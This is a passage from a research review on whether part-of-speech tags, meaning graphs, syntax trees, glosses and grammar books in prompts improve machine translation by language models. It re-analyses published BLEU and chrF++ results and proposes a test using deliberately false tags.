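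Some stock phrases persist too. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in model-written English and 7 times in comparable human text. More recent models have other habits. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) paraphrased 14 models' writing by translating it into Japanese and back, then compared the originals with the paraphrases. For nearly all the leading models, the originals contained more rare word combinations in chat, coding answers and essays.

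These habits seem to come mainly from the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. Reinhart and colleagues found that the Llama 3 base models, which lack this training, used most features at nearly human rates. Merx and colleagues instead attribute the formal default in translation to the text models first learn from. Both explanations could be true, since one study measured English prose and the other mostly forms of address in other languages. If later training is the main cause of the dense style, a more detailed description of the genre may not remove it. More training may work better. *llm style* describes an experiment in which training models on real tweets greatly reduced the differences between their tweets and human ones.

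## Adding part-of-speech tags and other grammatical annotations

The English word "book" becomes "livre" in French if it is a noun and "réserver" if it is a verb. A part-of-speech (POS) tag marks which it is, so tags in a prompt could prevent a wrong translation. They can't help with a word like "system", whose two Chinese translations are both nouns.

In the format that Gao and colleagues used, with a separate row of tags from Stanza, "I want to book a room" looks like this:

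    [sentence] I want to book a room .
    [POS] PRON VERB PART VERB DET NOUN PUNCT

To learn from the tags that "book" is a verb, the model has to match the fourth tag to the fourth word by position. It rarely needs to, because the surrounding words, here "want to" and "a room", already show this. Stanza also works out its tags from the sentence alone, so a good reader could infer the same information from the words. Tags should help mainly where Stanza analyses a sentence correctly and the model would not have.

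### ChatGPT with and without tags

To isolate the effect of the tags, we have to compare each tagged prompt with the same prompt without tags. Gao and colleagues added tags to two prompts, one that named the translation direction and one that named the domain. These are the BLEU scores:

| Direction | Direction named | With tags | Change | Domain named | With tags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
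| English–French | 45.85 | 47.11 | +1.26 | 45.92 | 46.93 | +1.01 |
| English–Spanish | 23.47 | 23.69 | +0.22 | 23.33 | 23.92 | +0.59 |
| French–Spanish | 21.92 | 22.20 | +0.28 | 22.13 | 22.58 | +0.45 |
| Spanish–French | 26.66 | 26.35 | −0.31 | 26.05 | 26.19 | +0.14 |
| Spanish–English | 27.10 | 26.42 | −0.68 | 26.89 | 26.37 | −0.52 |
| French–English | 50.18 | 48.87 | −1.31 | 49.68 | 49.33 | −0.35 |

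BLEU rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, and the average change was less than a tenth of a point.

The paper reports larger gains, such as 2.08 points for English–French. That figure compares the tagged prompt with the bare request, so it includes the 0.82 points gained by naming the translation direction. The paper also reports that tags lowered scores for translation into English, although the tagged prompts beat the bare request there by 0.95 to 4.47 points. It evidently measures the gains against the bare request and these losses against the same prompts without tags.

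Tags raised all four scores for translation from English and lowered all four for translation into English. The gains may arise because English has few word endings, so many of its words could be nouns or verbs, and a tag shows which. French and Spanish endings often show the word class already, but that doesn't explain why the scores for translation into English fell, since tags that repeat what the endings show should make no difference.

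Gao and colleagues suspect that the tags introduced noise or made the input more complex. Either could explain a loss, but French–Spanish translation also used French source sentences, so it should have had the same problem, yet both of its scores rose.

Sampling error explains this pattern at least as well. Each score is an average over three small samples, and no change is larger than 1.31 points. The two prompts probably used the same sentences, so the eight results involving English are closer to four independent results. If tags had no real effect, four directions would split this neatly about one time in eight. BLEU and TER, which counts edits, also give conflicting results in three of the twelve comparisons. When the prompt named the direction, tags lowered BLEU for both French–English and Spanish–English but improved TER.

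ChatGPT did at least understand the format. It translated the sentence and left the row of tags out of its answer.

A second experiment put the tags inside the sentence, as in "pick (Verb) your (Pronoun) size (Noun)". This removes the need to match a row of tags to a row of words, but it interrupts the text. A similar idea, labelling individual words by domain, had made another model's translations worse. Jiao, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested five levels of prompt on English and Chinese text in *Gradable ChatGPT Translation Evaluation*. The level that added tags had a better BLEU score than the level below (41.25 compared with 40.25) but a worse TER (122.78 compared with 117.12).

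Jiao and colleagues also asked three translators to grade Chinese versions of a laptop advertisement. They report an overall grade of 8.0 out of 10 without tags and 8.2 with them, but the translators' individual marks, combined using the paper's weights, come to about 8.3 for both. Only the tagged prompt stated that the text advertised an electronic product. Jiao and colleagues concede that the advertisement's grammar was unlikely to confuse ChatGPT. They expect tags to matter more in legal and medical texts but did not test any.

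### Why tags worked better in trained systems

The idea of supplying tags came from systems that could learn to use them. In *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Haddow (2016) argued for adding grammatical information, citing a neural system that translated "close" in "We thought a win like this might be close" as the German verb "schließen" (to close something) instead of the adjective "nah".

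Like the word-feature system for domains, the network stored each word's tag in the list of numbers representing that word. The tag took up ten of the 500 numbers, so the list stayed the same length. The network learned from 4.2 million sentence pairs tagged by a program.

On the 2016 news test, POS tags alone raised BLEU from 27.8 to 28.9 for English–German and from 31.4 to 32.4 for German–English, both statistically significant gains. A system that also received dictionary forms, syntactic roles and other features scored 28.4 and 32.9 and translated "close" correctly. With millions of extra machine-translated training pairs, the full set of features still added a point for German–English, but only 0.1 for English–German. Sennrich and Haddow predicted that more capable networks might benefit less from such features.

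A network trained this way can learn how each tag changes the translation of a word such as "close". Its training data also includes the tagging program's typical mistakes, so it can learn when to rely on the tags. A prompted model has not had this training with Stanza's tags, and in the format used for ChatGPT it also has to match each tag to its word.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, describe this difference mathematically. Let g be a function that turns the input x into some representation, such as a sentence with annotations, and let h be the function that turns this representation into an answer. The best representation then depends on whether h can change:

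trained system: choose g so that the simplest possible h maps g(x) to the correct answer

fixed model: choose g so that the average error of h_LLM(g(x)) is as small as possible

Here, the "simplest" h is the one that takes the shortest program to compute. Digits are a better representation for arithmetic than words, for example, because a program that adds 388 and 12 can be shorter than one that first has to interpret "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve". But h_LLM is whatever function the language model has already learned. The model was trained on far more ordinary sentences than grammatical notation, so a plain sentence may work better than a more precise representation.

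### Meaning graphs and syntax trees

Jin and colleagues tested this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of the people, things and events in it and the relations between them. They generated the graphs with a program and added them to GPT-4's prompts, with a note that the model could refer to them if they helped. The table shows each task's score without a graph, the change when the prompt included one, and the share of answers that got better or worse.

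| Task | No graph | Change with graph | Better (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.5 | 20.2 |
| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.5 | 21.2 |
| Detecting logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Extracting events from medical papers | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.8 | 11.7 |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The graphs changed the quality of more than a third of GPT-4's translations, but more got worse than got better. Classifiers trained to predict which inputs would benefit had limited success, so it would be hard to use the graphs only where they help.

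Mistakes in the graphs do not seem to be the main cause. When GPT-4 identified names in 131 sentences, graphs drawn by experts raised its score by 0.03 points and automatic graphs raised it by 1.91. The difference could easily be chance in such a small test.

A correct graph can also mislead the model. In "Her swan song disappointed her fans", the graph represents "swan song" as a kind of song, which makes the graph more similar to the one for "bird song" than to the one for "final performance". On two sets of paraphrases containing slang, adding graphs lowered the score by 6.6 and 8.8 points.

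GPT-4 could interpret the notation. In 50 paraphrase problems, it listed the similarities and differences between two graphs almost perfectly, but its final answer agreed with that list only 80% of the time. *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (2025) also reports that models given worked examples could do some tasks reasonably well from the graph alone. A model can therefore interpret an annotation correctly even when adding it to the sentence helps little.

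Syntax trees, which show how the words in a sentence depend on each other, have helped a newer model with a more grammatical task. In *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had to find the phrase that fills each role in a sentence, such as the performer of the action. Without a tree, the model sometimes cut a phrase short, marking only "Fruit", for example. With a tree, it marked the whole phrase, and its overall score improved. The tree supplies part of the answer in this task because it shows which words belong together. Translation requires that information too, but a capable model can usually get it from the sentence.

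Syntax can still be useful when it is part of a current model's training. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) added a component for syntax trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and trained it. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 81.7% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and from 72.3% to 80.4% when the questions had different grammar but the same meaning. Some of the gain probably came from the extra training, since a version that apparently had the training but no syntax component scored 78.5% on the original questions and 74.8% on the changed ones.

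### Languages the model barely knows

A model can infer the grammar of English or French without annotations. It often can't do this for a language that hardly appears in its training data, so annotations should help most with such languages. But the materials available for them usually combine grammar with vocabulary and translated sentences, so researchers have to separate the effects of each.

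*Hire a Linguist!* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes LingoLLM, a system for languages such as Gitksan, spoken in Canada, and Manchu, spoken in China. One program splits each word into a stem and grammatical features, and another looks up the stems in a dictionary. GPT-4 then receives the result along with a grammar book or a summary of one. Over ten translation directions, BLEU rose from 0.5 with a plain request to 8.2 with the dictionary alone and 10.5 with the full system. The dictionary accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

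The grammatical features clearly mattered in some sentences. Given one set of Gitksan stems, which the dictionary rendered as "what shoot goose moose", GPT-4 produced "Did the moose shoot the grouse?" When the verb was also marked as having "you" as its subject, GPT-4 correctly translated the sentence as a question about what "you" had shot. On the Gitksan test set, adding the features raised BLEURT, a learned score similar to COMET, from 0.457 to 0.545. The features restored information that the dictionary lookup had removed, which POS tags on an English sentence don't do because the model still has the original words.

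Linguists use glosses to give the meaning and grammatical features of each part of a word. The Swahili verb "alimwona", for example, might have the gloss "3SG-PST-see-FV", in which 3SG means third person singular, PST means past and FV marks a final vowel. *GrammaMT* (Ramos, Chimoto and colleagues, 2024) tested glosses with Llama 3 70B on four endangered languages. All the prompts below contained the same 21 translated examples.

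| Glosses in the prompt | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 3.94 |
| On the examples only | 3.41 |
| On the examples, and the model glosses the new sentence itself | 4.25 |
| On the examples, and a specialised program glosses the new sentence | 15.97 |

An accurate gloss of the new sentence helped greatly. For Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, Llama glossed fewer than 21% of words correctly, while the specialised program got up to 88% right. When another model, Mixtral, wrote its own glosses, its average translation score fell from 4.16 to 2.56.

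Much of the gain must come from vocabulary, since the gloss of "alimwona" contains the English word "see". To check whether the grammar also helped, Ramos and colleagues deleted the grammatical labels from expert glosses but kept the English words, and the translations got worse. This is the best evidence here that grammatical labels in a prompt can improve a translation, although the researchers did not test false labels of the same length.

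In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 337 Manchu sentences into English, adding the materials to the prompt one at a time. Each row of the table adds to the prompt in the row above. The last column is an automatic score for similarity in meaning to the reference translation.

| Added to the prompt | BLEU | Similarity |
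|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 3.44 | 34.21 |
| Words split into stems and suffixes | 3.10 | 33.49 |
| Dictionary entries | 7.40 | 58.91 |
| Explanations of the suffixes | 7.47 | 59.78 |
| Common phrases | 7.55 | 61.07 |
| Ten similar sentences with translations | 8.84 | 61.35 |
| Grammar excerpts with examples | 8.90 | 60.40 |
| Request to annotate the grammar first | 8.01 | 59.81 |

The dictionary made by far the largest difference. Grammar excerpts barely changed BLEU and slightly lowered the similarity score. Asking GPT-4o to annotate the sentence before translating lowered both scores, because the annotation step introduced errors.

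GPT-4o might have ignored the grammar because it already knew some Manchu. To test how much models relied on prior knowledge, the researchers replaced every Manchu letter with another in the sentences, dictionary and examples, so that "amban" became "encep". Most models' scores fell only slightly, so these models were relying mainly on the materials in the prompt. They relied more on the dictionary and translated sentences than on the grammar.

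Grammatical features helped more in Gitksan than suffix explanations did in Manchu. One likely reason is that Manchu verbs do not show who performs the action, so the explanations could not correct errors like the one about the moose. The prompts also differed, since GPT-4o's Manchu prompt already showed the suffixes before the explanations were added.

### Splitting a grammar book in two

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, most directly separated the effect of grammatical explanations from that of translated examples. They split a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, an Indonesian language practically absent from training data, into its translated examples and its explanations. They did the same with grammars of Guarani and Nepali, which models know better. The table shows how well Gemini 1.5 Flash translated with each part of the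 Kalamang and Guarani books, measured in chrF++, which scores overlap with a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | English–Kalamang | Kalamang–English | English–Guarani | Guarani–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |

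The examples made up less than a fifth of the Kalamang book but worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For Guarani, the explanations made translation worse overall. The Nepali scores hardly changed.

For translation into Kalamang, the whole book beat the examples by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanations also mention Kalamang words that occur in the test. Across their prompts, they could predict the score from the share of test words in the prompt. This does not prove that the explanations were useless, since prompts that cover more words also tend to contain more examples. But when they put the examples into a regular format with glosses, the score rose to 33.7, which made up most of the difference without any explanations.

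The researchers also looked for tasks where grammar would help. They kept the examples but replaced the explanations with a structured list of grammatical features, such as word order. With this list, Gemini was up to three percentage points better at telling a Kalamang sentence from a scrambled version of it. It also glossed 46.1% of word parts correctly, up from 45.4% with the examples alone. They conclude that models can use grammar for suitable tasks, but the glossing test had only 97 sentences, so the 0.7-point gain is weak support.

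A person can apparently get more from the same kind of material than a model can. One member of the LingoLLM team, who knew no Manchu, spent two hours translating 35 sentences with a dictionary and a grammar. The translations scored 20.3 BLEU, compared with 9.1 for the system. All of these grammar-book experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may make better use of written explanations.

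### How to test false tags

Nobody seems to have published a translation test with deliberately false or shuffled POS tags. In the nearest experiment, Jin and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the prompt in a name-identification task. Deleting parts of the graph made GPT-4's answers slightly worse, and deleting parts of the sentence made them much worse, but this tested missing annotations rather than false ones. The inaccurate glosses that Mixtral and Llama wrote did contain false information, but they mixed wrong grammar with wrong word meanings, so they don't show the effect of wrong grammar alone.

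"I saw her duck" would make a good test sentence because a single tag separates its two meanings. If "duck" is a noun, the French is "J'ai vu son canard", and if it is a verb, "Je l'ai vue se baisser". A model that uses the tags should switch between these translations when the tag changes. In "Her duck laid an egg", tagging "duck" as a verb is wrong. If the model still writes "canard", it has given the words of the sentence more weight than the tag. If it writes "se baisser", it has followed the wrong tag. Some other mistake would suggest that the tag disrupted the translation but the model did not follow it.

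The results should include the number of target words that change meaning, as in a test of false domain labels. The "correct" tags would also need checking by hand, since an automatic tagger's mistakes would put false tags in the correct-tag condition.

Shuffling the whole row of tags is an additional control, because it changes only their order. However, a shuffled row often describes an impossible sentence, so the model may ignore it. A single false tag in an otherwise correct row is harder to detect. Replacing tags such as NOUN and VERB with arbitrary letters would show how much of the effect comes from the added text alone.

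The same test could show why tags lowered ChatGPT's scores for translation into English. If the tagger's mistakes caused the drop, correcting them by hand should remove it. If the extra complexity caused it, the drop should remain both with perfect tags and with arbitrary letters in their place. If the drop was only sampling error, it should disappear when the model translates all 1,012 sentences in Flores-101 instead of small samples.
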